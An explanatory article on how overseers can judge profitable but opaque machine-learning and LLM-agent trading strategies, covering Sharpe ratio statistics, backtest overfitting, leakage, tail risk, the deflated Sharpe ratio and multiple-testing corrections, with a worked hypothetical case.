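# Judging profitable but opaque learned strategies when results are noisy

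## The problem: good results from a strategy nobody can read

In quantitative finance, a strategy is a rule that turns information into decisions, such as what to buy and sell. People used to write most of these rules themselves, often starting from an academic paper that gave a reason for some pattern in prices. With machine learning, a firm can instead have a program search past data for relationships that would have made money, without needing a reason for them. The result can be an opaque strategy, meaning that people can see the data going in and the trades coming out, but not the reasons for the trades.

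Firms disagree about whether to rely on such strategies. In the Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*, Lueck, a co-founder of the hedge fund Aspect Capital, refused to put his name on trades when "I have no idea why it took these positions". But Cliff Asness, co-founder of the investment firm AQR, told the newspaper in 2025 that AQR was using patterns its own researchers sometimes could not explain. By then machine learning powered about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025). Asness conceded that a very good period had made this easier, and that a bad one would make it a little harder to explain to investors. Good results had partly replaced reasons as grounds for trusting the strategy, and an overseer has to judge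 whether those results are sufficient.

The overseer is whoever must decide whether to trust the strategy, how far, and when to stop it. This might be a bank's risk officer, a pension fund choosing a manager, or an individual investing their savings by phone. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed 3,505 accounts in which users had given real cryptocurrency to trading agents built on language models. They found no edge in predicting the direction of prices, either in these accounts or in a second fleet of agents.

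### The basic terms

The usual first evidence for a strategy is a backtest, a simulation of how it would have done on past data. For example, to test the rule "buy any stock that fell more than 5% yesterday and sell it a week later", a researcher runs it through ten years of recorded prices, subtracts trading costs and adds up the profit.

To compare strategies, people mostly use the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what cash earns) by the standard deviation of returns:

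$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\text{average return} - \text{risk-free rate}}{\text{standard deviation of returns}}$$

The Sharpe ratio is usually given as an annual figure. If a fund returns an average of 10% a year with a standard deviation of 12%, and cash pays 4%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) gives a ratio of 0.98 for the S&P 500 index of large American stocks from 1992 to 1999, a very good period. Even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has very noisy returns. If its daily returns follow a bell curve, it beats cash on only 52 or 53 days in every 100.

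Backtests take little effort, so the researcher with the 5% rule can also try 4%, 6% and other numbers until one works. It therefore matters which data she used. In-sample data are the data someone used to build or choose the strategy, and out-of-sample data are data nobody used for either. If she picked 5% because it did best from 2010 to 2019, those years are in-sample. The years from 2020 on are out-of-sample until she looks at them and goes back to change the rule.

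Exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding a known risk, such as the whole stock market. Alpha is the part left after removing known exposures. Analysts separate them with a regression:

$$R_t = \alpha + \beta M_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the strategy's return above cash in period $t$, $M_t$ is the market's return above cash, $\beta$ is the strategy's sensitivity to the market and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.9, and in some year the market beats cash by 10 points while the strategy beats it by 12. Market exposure explains 9 of the 12 points, and an investor could have earned those from a cheap index fund. The other 3 are alpha plus that year's luck, and one year of data is not enough to separate them.

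In AI research, outcome supervision means judging or training a system by its results, and process supervision means judging or training it by the steps it took. A trading desk uses outcome supervision when it pays its traders on profit, and process supervision when its risk committee reads the argument for each trade before approving it.

Even in school arithmetic, a model can reach the right answer through faulty working. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of a language model, one trained on whether its final answers were right and the other on step-by-step solutions written by people. They got similar shares of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when human graders read the working behind correct answers, they found at least one bad step in 19.8% of cases for the first version and 11.4%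 for the second. The graders disagreed often enough that both figures are rough. An overseer who checked only the final answers would have missed all of these errors.

Bank regulators ask for both kinds of judgement. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US agencies in April 2026, combines "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what happened, with a review of "conceptual soundness", meaning the model's design and assumptions. The agencies want models to be challenged by people with expertise, independence and enough standing to force a change. They also accept that for some models, studying the theory may be less practical than using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. But the guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies considered too new.

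An overseer who can't read a strategy can judge it by little except its results. Market results are far weaker evidence than answers to arithmetic problems, because a bad strategy can easily have a good year.

### What could have produced the record

An excellent record may reflect skill, meaning that the strategy has learned something real about the market that will remain profitable. But luck in a single draw, selection among many attempts, leakage, ordinary exposure and hidden tail risk can all produce the same record. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

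Luck affects trading results more than most people expect. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran trading agents built on language models through three past stretches of the US stock market. When two runs of the same model differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The gap between the best and worst models on the 2026 data was 8.7 points, so the seeds would determine much of the order in a ranking based on one run per model. Luck can mislead experienced investors too. In *I Let an AI Test My Life's Work*, Spitznagel (2026), a retired portfolio manager, had an AI system test his own strategy and found no edge over chance.

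A strategy chosen from many candidates may have a good record only because of luck. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) describes a financial adviser who writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that a stock will rise and half that it will fall. The next month the adviser writes only to those who got the correct prediction, and splits them again. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row. They are right that ten correct guesses in a row have a 1-in-1,024 chance of happening, but they don't know about the letters sent to everyone else.

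A trial is one evaluation of one candidate strategy in a backtest, whether or not anyone reports it. Choosing a strategy because it fits the noise in past data is backtest overfitting. Bailey and colleagues built a program that generates random prices, which no rule can predict, and then tries every setting of a simple monthly trading rule. In one run, the best setting had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used to choose it and −0.18 on fresh random prices. Over 400 runs, the best settings' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 on the prices used to choose them and zero on fresh prices. Statisticians can correct for this search if someone recorded the number of trials.

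Leakage occurs when a strategy is tested with information it could not have had at the time. It is usually accidental. Wang gives the example of a rule that buys a stock after a headline about good earnings and bets against it after a bad one. When headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, as in many news backtests, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the test traded on them before they were published, a mistake nobody could detect from the profit figure alone. When the test used the actual publication times and traded at the next market opening, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

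Exposure to the market and to familiar investment styles, such as favouring growth stocks or recent winners, is the least interesting explanation for good results and probably the most common. In Wang's 91 runs of six models, such exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run had a statistically significant alpha. The profits are real, but the investor may be paying for skill and getting market returns, and will find this out when the market falls.

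Tail risk, the risk of rare and very large losses, can make a record look better than skill would. Lo simulated a hypothetical hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, using actual market prices from 1992 to 1999. It returned 2,721%, against 367% for the S&P 500, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.94 and only six losing months out of 96. The fund sold put options, which work here as insurance against a crash. The seller collects a premium almost every month but owes a very large sum in the rare month when the index drops far enough. The index's worst monthly loss in those eight years was 8.9%, so the sample had no month like October 1987, when the index lost more than a fifth of its value.

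A recent case shows how much a fund's measured return can depend on the dates chosen. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, used borrowed money to make concentrated bets on AI companies. People chose these positions for reasons they could state, so the strategy was not opaque. The fund reported a 439% return for the first half of 2026. It then lost 65% in the third quarter, when prices turned and its banks demanded cash, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). The fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September, but an investor who had joined at the end of June had lost about two thirds of their money.

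Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that the fund's 439% first-half return was itself evidence against skill. Suppose the fund had a huge true edge of 40% a year over cash, with a standard deviation of 50%. Under John Kelly's 1956 formula, its money would compound fastest if it borrowed enough to hold about 1.6 times its own capital ($0.40 / 0.50^2$). Even then, the fund should expect to compound at about 17% in half a year, and a 439% half-year would occur less than once a century. Brown was writing after the forced sale, which makes the diagnosis easier, and the once-a-century figure depends on the edge and volatility assumed. But the calculation needs no inside knowledge, so investors could have done it when the fund reported the return in a letter on July 24, six days before the sale.

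Even a skilled strategy can fail because of crowding, when many traders hold similar positions and one trader's selling causes losses for the others. This happened to quantitative stock funds in August 2007, and AI may make it more likely. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, from the McCombs School of Business, warns that dozens of funds building on the same two or three language models and reading the same news will converge on the same trades. A fund would not be able to detect this from its own record.

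No single test covers all of these. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) planted a strategy that could see future data among candidates that could not. It had an implausibly high Sharpe ratio of 35, and it passed both standard statistical tests for backtest overfitting. The tests worked as designed, because they check whether a result could come from searching through noise, and this result came from using future data.

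### Why finance, and where it is peculiar

Investors were judging strategies they could not read long before machine learning, because hedge fund managers kept their methods secret. Lo describes the conflict in 2001 between managers, who feared that rivals would copy their trades, and institutions, which had duties to their own clients and needed to understand what they were buying. Those investors had a lot of money at stake, decades of price data on which to test claims, and regular failures to learn from.

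Investors can see every trade a fund makes and still miss its risk. Lo describes a second imaginary fund that reports every position in 500 securities. In the one security Lo works through, the weekly holdings look like ordinary buying on dips and selling on rises, but they reproduce the payoff of selling crash insurance.

Much of this applies to other fields. Gencay points out that any AI system that searches through possible solutions and reports its own best result will inflate that result in the same way. The tendency of profitable patterns to be traded away is more particular to markets. Once enough people know that a certain kind of stock tends to rise, they buy it early, and the profit shrinks.

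*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) finds that the Sharpe ratios of 72 published patterns in stock returns fell by about half after publication. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) estimates that the median published pattern earned about 48 basis points a month across all stocks through 2005, and about 19 since. Among large stocks, which are the easiest to trade in size, it has earned about 7 since 2005.

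Competition is only part of the cause, because some published patterns were overfitted from the start and their true returns were always lower than they seemed. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) attributes 38 points of a 50% fall in returns after publication to a real decline in the patterns' expected returns. So a trading strategy that stops working may once have been good. A rule for reading X-rays does not get worse because a second hospital adopts it, so an overseer outside finance should not assume that good strategies fade at the rate they do in markets.

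### A worked case

A hypothetical firm trains 100 candidate strategies and backtests them all on the same five years of daily returns, about 1,260 trading days. The candidates' Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the highest is 1.5. If the best strategy's returns had a standard deviation of 10% a year, it would have beaten cash by an average of 15 percentage points a year. Nobody at the firm can explain its trades, and the risk committee has to decide whether to give it money, how much, and when to take the money back.

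The committee should first ask how much five years of returns could show about any strategy, then allow for this one having been chosen over 99 other candidates. Next, they should check the test for data leaks, try the strategy on new data, and compare it with simple and random alternatives. If it passes, they should look for the risk of rare large losses and for other traders holding the same positions, since a good record may not show either. Then they can decide how much explanation to demand, what limits to set, and what would make them stop using the strategy.

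## How much the record could show

Before looking at a strategy's result, an overseer can work out whether its record is long enough to distinguish skill from luck. The calculation needs only the number of years in the record and a guess at how good the strategy might be. Many strategies have records that are too short, so their results, good or poor, are only weak evidence about skill.

### The square root of the years

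Suppose a strategy has no skill, so its true average return above cash is zero. Over any particular stretch of years, luck will still push its average a little above or below zero. If each year's return is independent of the others and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $T$ years has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, which statisticians call its standard error. The t-statistic is the number of standard errors between the observed average $\bar{r}$ and zero:

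$$t = \frac{\bar{r}}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\bar{r}}{\sigma}\sqrt{T} = \text{Sharpe ratio} \times \sqrt{\text{years}}$$

If returns are also roughly normal (bell-shaped), a strategy with no skill has about a 1-in-44 chance of a t above 2. Many researchers treat 2 as the minimum for taking a result seriously.

Recording returns daily instead of yearly doesn't reduce the number of years needed. There are about 252 trading days in a year, so daily data give 252 times as many observations, but the daily Sharpe ratio is smaller than the annual one by a factor of $\sqrt{252}$. The t-statistic is the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of observations, so it is about the same for five years of daily returns as for five yearly returns.

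Setting t to 2 and solving for the years gives $(2/\text{Sharpe ratio})^2$:

| True Sharpe ratio | Years until t averages 2 | Years for an 80% chance that t exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The middle column follows the usual rule of thumb, which understates how many years are needed. After 11 years, a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 has a t of 2 on average, so bad luck will leave it below 2 about half the time. The chance that a good strategy passes the test is called the test's power, and raising it to 80% takes about twice as many years. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list neglect of power as one of five common mistakes in using the ratio.

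Even strategies with decades of research behind them can fall short of statistical significance on a fairly long record. Gencay tested a simple momentum rule, which holds markets that have been rising and otherwise stays in cash, on 39 exchange-traded funds. Over nine years of data not used to design it, the rule earned 55%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, which gives a t-statistic of only about 1.5. If 0.49 is the true ratio, the expected t-statistic would reach 2 after about 17 years.

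The hypothetical firm's strategy does far better. Its Sharpe ratio is 1.5 over five years, so t is $1.5 \times \sqrt{5} = 3.35$. If the firm had tried only this one strategy, that would look decisive, because a strategy with no skill would do so well about once in 2,500 attempts. (The firm tried 100, which changes the calculation a lot.)

### The margin of error

A t of 3.35 is evidence that the true ratio is above zero, but the risk committee also needs to know how far above. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the standard error of the ratio itself. For independent, normal returns it is approximately

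$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}SR^2}{n}}$$

where $SR$ is the Sharpe ratio per period and $n$ is the number of periods. The 1 in the numerator comes from uncertainty about the average return, and the other term from uncertainty about the standard deviation. With daily data the second term is tiny, so the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is close to $1/\sqrt{\text{years}}$.

For the hypothetical strategy, this gives a standard error of about 0.45 and a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.4. A strategy at the bottom of that range would be useful but unremarkable, while one at the top would be extraordinary, and the committee would want to give them very different amounts of money.

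Even ten years of returns leave a wide range of plausible Sharpe ratios. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives a 95% interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the stock market as a whole from 2011 to 2020. Many tests of AI trading systems use much shorter periods. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which uses Lo's formula, evaluated its pre-registered strategies on 139 trading days. Over that period, the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.35, so a strategy would need a ratio of about 2.7 to reach a t-statistic of 2.

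All of this assumes that returns are independent, and they often aren't. If good months tend to follow good months, gains and losses cancel out less over a year, so annual returns vary more than they would if months were independent. Multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by $\sqrt{12}$ then gives an annual figure that is too high. Lo found that this could overstate a hedge fund's ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting for it could change the ranking of funds dramatically. If the hypothetical firm's ratio were overstated by that much, the correct ratio would be 0.91 instead of 1.5, and t would be 2.03 instead of 3.35.

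Volatility also clusters into calm and wild stretches. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard error that allows for this. An overseer who uses the simple formula should treat its answer as a best case, since real returns usually break its assumptions in ways that weaken the evidence.

### Adjusting for lopsided returns and extreme days

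The normality assumption matters most for strategies that make small, steady gains and occasionally lose a lot. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, introduced the probabilistic Sharpe ratio to correct for this. It is the estimated probability that the true ratio is above some benchmark $SR^*$, which might be zero or the ratio of an alternative investment:

$$PSR(SR^*) = \Phi\left(\frac{\widehat{SR} - SR^*}{\sqrt{V/(n-1)}}\right), \qquad V = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\widehat{SR}^2 - \gamma_3\widehat{SR} + \tfrac{1}{4}(\gamma_4 - 3)\widehat{SR}^2$$

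Here $\widehat{SR}$ is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, and $\Phi$ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The skewness, $\gamma_3$, is negative when the largest moves are mostly losses. The kurtosis, $\gamma_4$, is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns are more common. For a bell curve the last two terms of $V$ are zero, so the standard error is the same as Lo's, with $n-1$ in place of $n$. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase $V$, which moves the probability closer to a half.

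In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado (2017) describes a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If the returns were normal, the probability that the true ratio is above zero would be 0.982, which exceeds the usual threshold of 0.95. Correcting for the fund's skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2 lowers the probability to 0.913. A third year of similar returns would have raised it to 0.953. The correction can use only losses already in the record, so it barely lowers the probability for a fund that has not yet crashed.

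The same formula, solved for $n$, gives the minimum track record length, the number of periods an observed ratio needs before it counts as above the benchmark:

$$n_{\min} = 1 + V\left(\frac{z}{\widehat{SR} - SR^*}\right)^2$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. By López de Prado's tables, a strategy with normal daily returns and an observed ratio of 1.5 needs 1.2 years to show that its true ratio is above zero, 2.7 years to show that it is above 0.5, and 10.9 years to show that it is above 1. The hypothetical firm has five years. Leaving aside the other 99 candidates, it could claim that its strategy has some skill, but not that the true ratio is above 1.

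Weak results can need very long records. An index of technology hedge funds in the same tables had a ratio of 0.23, and it would have needed a 50-year record for that ratio to count as better than zero.

Some firms have built this check into their software. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) write in *Equity Strategy Backtesting* that their company's trading platform, Minerva, does not give its seal of robustness to any strategy whose record is shorter than the minimum. A strategy must pass four other tests to get the seal, because one with a long enough record may still be overfitted or have worked in only one kind of market.

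### When many decisions can replace many years

A trader who makes thousands of separate bets a day can show skill within weeks. Suppose each bet wins or loses the same amount, and the trader is right 51% of the time. The average gain per bet is 0.02 of the stake, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. After $n$ independent bets, the t-statistic is $0.02\sqrt{n}$ on average, which reaches 2 at 10,000 bets. That takes two weeks of trading at 1,000 bets a day, or 192 years at one bet a week.

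By the same formula, the fast trader's tiny edge, repeated 250,000 times a year, gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 10. The weekly trader has the same edge per bet but a ratio of only 0.14. A short record can therefore be enough to show a fast strategy's skill, while a slow strategy that is just as skilled at each decision may never have a long enough record to show it.

In practice two weeks would be too short, because trades made close together are partly the same bet. Gencay estimates that a high-frequency trader can build up enough evidence in months. How much repetition costs depends on the correlation between bets, $\rho$. If every pair of $n$ bets has the same correlation, they are worth only

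$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 100 stocks bought on the same day, with a correlation of 0.2 between the bets, that comes to 4.8. Buying 1,000 stocks would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 5. A firm might therefore present a backtest with 50,000 trades as overwhelming evidence when most of the trades were repeats of a few bets, such as that technology stocks would rise.

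### The noise in AI trading agents

AI agents add a source of luck that fixed rules lack, since the same model can make different trades when given the same data twice. Wang measured this with the rta-bench-1 benchmark.

Across 54 pairs of runs with different seeds, returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. When Wang repeated 24 runs with the original seeds on slightly changed code, returns still moved by an average of 5.4 points. Both gaps are large compared with the 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026, and some models' figures came from very few runs. With stock names and dates hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 8.1% on a single run and GPT-5.6 Luna came second with 7.8% over six runs, but that order could easily change if someone repeated the test.

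More runs would average out the randomness in the model's choices but not the noise from the market, because every run on the 2026 data faces the same market. The market noise is also large. Across the 26 leaderboard entries that Wang started from, the median width of the 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was 3.9. Lo's formula gives almost the same width for one year of returns ($2 \times 1.96 \times 1 = 3.9$). An agent with an observed ratio of 1.5 could therefore have a true ratio anywhere from about −0.5 to 3.5.

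Noise also limits what can be concluded from Wang's finding that none of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. A single run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would have needed an estimated alpha of about 14% to reach significance. An agent with a true alpha of 5%, which is more than most fund managers achieve, would have fallen short about nine times in ten.

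Pooling the runs gives stronger evidence. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also scored 9,101 individual purchases and sales by how the stock did against an S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days. The decisions lost 0.10% on average, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. The first calculation allows for correlation by grouping repeated runs of a model in the same market, and the second by grouping decisions made on the same day. Together, these results make a useful average edge unlikely for these six models, though one could still be somewhat better than the rest.

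### What a pass is worth

An overseer can err by accepting a worthless strategy or by rejecting a good one. A stricter test makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. How often each error happens also depends on the base rate, which is the share of proposed strategies that are good.

Suppose a firm's researchers propose 1,000 strategies, each with a five-year record. One in ten is good, with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, and the rest have a true ratio of zero. If the committee accepts every strategy with a t-statistic above 2, it will accept about 59 of the 100 good ones and 20 of the 900 worthless ones, so roughly three quarters of those it accepts will be good. If only one proposal in 100 is good, the committee will accept about 6 good strategies and 23 worthless ones, so a strategy that passes the same test is probably worthless.

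Raising the threshold to a t of 3 would reduce the first error. If 100 of 1,000 proposals were good, only about one worthless strategy would pass, but the committee would also reject 78 of the good ones. As Gencay puts it, "Non-certification is not non-existence". Only more evidence, from more years or more independent decisions, reduces both errors.

Reading a probabilistic Sharpe ratio of 0.98 as a 98% chance that the strategy works ignores the base rate, and *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* lists this as one of five mistakes. For the hypothetical firm's strategy, a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years is about 148 times as likely if the true ratio is 1 as if it is zero. If one in ten of the firm's proposals is good, this one has a 94% chance of being good, and if one in 100 is good, the chance is 60%. Both figures assume that the firm did not choose the strategy for its result.

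Nobody knows the right base rate for trading strategies. Several recent studies have tried to infer it from the test statistics of published patterns, and concluded that most of the patterns are real. But López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026) prove in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance* that the share of false discoveries cannot be inferred from such statistics alone when researchers searched for the results and selected which to report. A firm could get a better estimate by counting how many of the strategies it approved went on to make money. Few firms will have approved enough for a precise estimate, so the committee should try a pessimistic base rate as well as its best guess and see whether its decision changes.

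## Counting every attempt before judging the best one

The hypothetical firm's strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, and a single worthless strategy would do that well only about once in 2,500 attempts. But the firm tried 100 strategies and chose the one with the highest ratio. The risk committee should therefore compare it with the best of 100 worthless strategies, which would usually look good too.

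### How good the luckiest strategy looks

Over one year, the Sharpe ratio of a fund with no skill has a standard error of about 1. Lo calculated that the best of five such funds would have a ratio of 1.16 on average. The best of 10 would average 1.54, and the best of 30 would average 2.04.

The best fund's ratio also varies less in larger groups. The standard deviation is 0.50 for the best of 30 funds, compared with 1.00 for a single fund. So an investor who looked only at each year's winner would see excellent results almost every year, usually from a different lucky fund.

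For other numbers of trials, the expected best result is approximately the standard deviation of the candidates' Sharpe ratios, $\sigma_{SR}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of trials, $N$:

$$SR_0 = K(N) \times \sigma_{SR}, \quad \text{where } K(N) \approx 0.423\, z(1/N) + 0.577\, z(1/eN)$$

Here $z(p)$ is the score, in standard deviations above the average, that a normal variable exceeds with probability $p$, and $e$ is about 2.718. The number 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and 0.423 is 1 minus it. The first $z$ term is the score that one worthless candidate in $N$ would exceed. The second is somewhat higher, and the formula includes it because the luckiest candidate sometimes scores far above the rest. For 30 trials the formula gives 2.07, close to Lo's 2.04.

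### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, used this expected best result as the benchmark in the probabilistic Sharpe ratio. The deflated Sharpe ratio is $PSR(SR_0)$, the estimated probability that the strategy's true ratio exceeds what the best of $N$ worthless trials would show by luck. For the hypothetical firm, the calculation has three steps:

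1. One normal score in 100 exceeds 2.33, and one in 272 exceeds 2.68. Weighting these by 0.423 and 0.577 gives a factor of 2.53.
2. The candidates' ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the luck threshold is $0.5 \times 2.53 = 1.27$.
3. The winner's ratio of 1.5 is 0.23 above the threshold, which is about half of its standard error of 0.45. With normal returns, that gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of about 0.70.

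The usual requirement is 0.95, so the strategy fails. But the result depends heavily on the number of trials:

| Independent trials | Factor $K(N)$ | Luck threshold | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | over 0.99 |
| 7 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.63 | 0.39 |

With only one trial there is nothing to choose between, so the threshold is zero. The correction does not penalize a firm that writes down a single strategy in advance and tests only that one. If researchers had tried and forgotten 900 similar strategies besides the 100 they reported, the correct threshold would be 0.39, and the committee could not tell this from the reported results.

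The 0.95 requirement is strict. To meet it after 100 independent trials, the firm's best strategy would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 2.0. If worthless strategies' ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 100 would reach 2.0 in only about one search in 300, but it would reach 1.5, the ratio the firm saw, in about one search in eight. As with the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, a value of 0.70 doesn't mean a 30% chance that the strategy is worthless.

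### When 100 trials are not 100 different ideas

A rule that buys stocks after a 5% fall and a rule that buys them after a 5.1% fall will make nearly the same trades, so testing the second hardly raises the chance of finding a winner by luck. The formula therefore needs the number of independent trials, as CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts, notes in its account of the method. If the firm's 100 strategies amounted to only seven independent ones and the standard deviation stayed at 0.5, the threshold would be 0.69 and the deflated ratio 0.96, so the strategy would pass.

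Searches by AI systems can contain a lot of repetition. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, measured it in searches where a language model proposed about 100 trading strategies. Counting the separate patterns of movement in the candidates' returns gave only 6 to 8 independent return streams per search, while the previous section's formula for correlated bets gave 10 to 32. In the hypothetical case, the strategy would pass if the count were nine or lower and fail otherwise, so the choice of measure could decide the outcome.

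The formula for correlated bets is a poor guide here because it describes how much information an average contains, while the committee is judging the best result. If every pair of the firm's 100 strategies had a correlation of 0.1, the formula would count them as about nine. But 90% of the variance in each strategy's results would still be specific to that strategy, and the expected best result would be only about 5% lower than if all 100 were independent. Seven would be the right count if the 100 strategies were seven groups of near-copies. A firm that wants to use a lower count because its strategies overlap should show the committee such groups, and otherwise use the full count.

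### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated Sharpe ratio relies on a formula for how lucky the winner could have been. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, proposed repeating the selection on different parts of the record to see whether it picks strategies that keep doing well. Their measure, the probability of backtest overfitting, is how often the in-sample winner falls below the median candidate on the data left out. They estimate it with a procedure called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

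1. Put the returns of all the candidates in a table, with a column for each candidate and a row for each day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, keeping the days within each block in order. The usual number is 16. The firm's five years would give blocks of about 79 trading days.
3. Choose eight blocks to serve as in-sample data and leave the other eight as out-of-sample data.
4. Find the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio on the in-sample half.
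5. Rank that candidate against all the others on the out-of-sample half, and note whether it falls below the median.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every possible choice of eight blocks. There are 12,870.
7. Divide the number of times the winner fell below the median by 12,870.

If in-sample performance contained no information about which candidates were better, the result would be around 0.5. A result near zero means the winners nearly always stayed in the top half. The procedure requires only the candidates' returns, so an overseer can use it on opaque strategies, as long as the firm kept the returns of the candidates it rejected.

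Bailey and colleagues estimated the probability of overfitting for a monthly trading rule with 8,800 possible settings. On random prices, the best setting had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 over about four years. Judged as a single trial, it had less than a 1% chance of having a true ratio below zero, but the probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a small real effect to the first five trading days of each month, the best setting had a ratio of 1.54 and the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

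The procedure distinguished the two cases, but the paper also calls it customary to reject anything above 5%. That cutoff would have rejected the setting that exploited a real effect.

The choice of candidates can distort the estimated probability of overfitting. Leaving out failed trials makes the estimate too low, and so does adding hopeless strategies that the winner easily beats. If the candidates are all good and perform about equally well, their ranks will change at random and the estimate will be high, even though any of them would be worth using. Bailey and colleagues warn against searching for the strategy with the lowest probability of overfitting, because a researcher can overfit to that measure too.

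### Hurdles for published research

In 2000, the economist Halbert White proposed another test, the Reality Check. The analyst first adjusts each candidate's returns so that the candidate has no average advantage over a benchmark. The analyst then builds thousands of artificial histories by drawing days at random from the real one, and records the best candidate's result in each. If these results often match or beat the real winner's, luck is a plausible explanation. Each artificial history uses the same days for every candidate, which preserves the similarity between near-copies, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the number of independent trials. Peter Hansen's 2005 version reduces the influence of very poor candidates, which can otherwise stop a good one from passing.

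These methods need a record of the candidates, and nobody has one for published research. Academics have tested hundreds of factors, and journals rarely publish the failures. A factor is a characteristic that might predict a stock's return, such as a low price relative to profits. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, estimated that a newly discovered factor needs a t-statistic above 3, instead of the usual 2. They concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026), in *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, also recommended a cutoff of at least 3, using a method that makes no assumption about the total number of tests.

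The hypothetical strategy's t-statistic of 3.35 would clear that hurdle, but the hurdle is fixed, however many strategies the firm tried. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to adjust for the number of trials. It multiplies the chance that one worthless strategy would do this well by the number of trials, which gives 100 × 1/2,500, or 4%, just under the usual 5% limit. The one-in-eight estimate above was higher because it used the candidates' observed standard deviation of 0.5, while noise alone would produce about 0.45. When a result is this close to the limit, small differences in method can change whether the strategy passes.

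Researchers also disagree about how bad the published record is. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) re-ran 452 published patterns and found that 65% failed even the ordinary test. In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen started from the 35% that passed and showed how different choices changed that share. It rose to 55.6% with their own sample and ways of building the factors, then to 61.3% when they left out factors that the original papers had not found significant, and then to 82.4% when they tested alpha instead of raw returns. A standard correction for multiple tests lowered it only to 75.6%.

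Jensen and colleagues prefer a Bayesian correction, which starts by assuming that every factor's alpha is zero and then estimates all the alphas together. With this correction, the share returns to 82.4%. Their 153 factors fall into 13 groups of related ideas, and a factor becomes more believable if similar ones have also worked, or if it has worked in other countries. Testing many factors can therefore strengthen the evidence for each one. Two of the three authors worked at AQR, which may use similar techniques, but they published their data and code so that others could check the results.

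Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, reached a similar conclusion from 156 published predictors. They estimated that correcting for publication bias reduces the average return by only 12%, and that a t-statistic of 1.8 is enough for predictors that have survived journal review. They argue mainly that the predictors' returns differ from one another too much for noise to explain.

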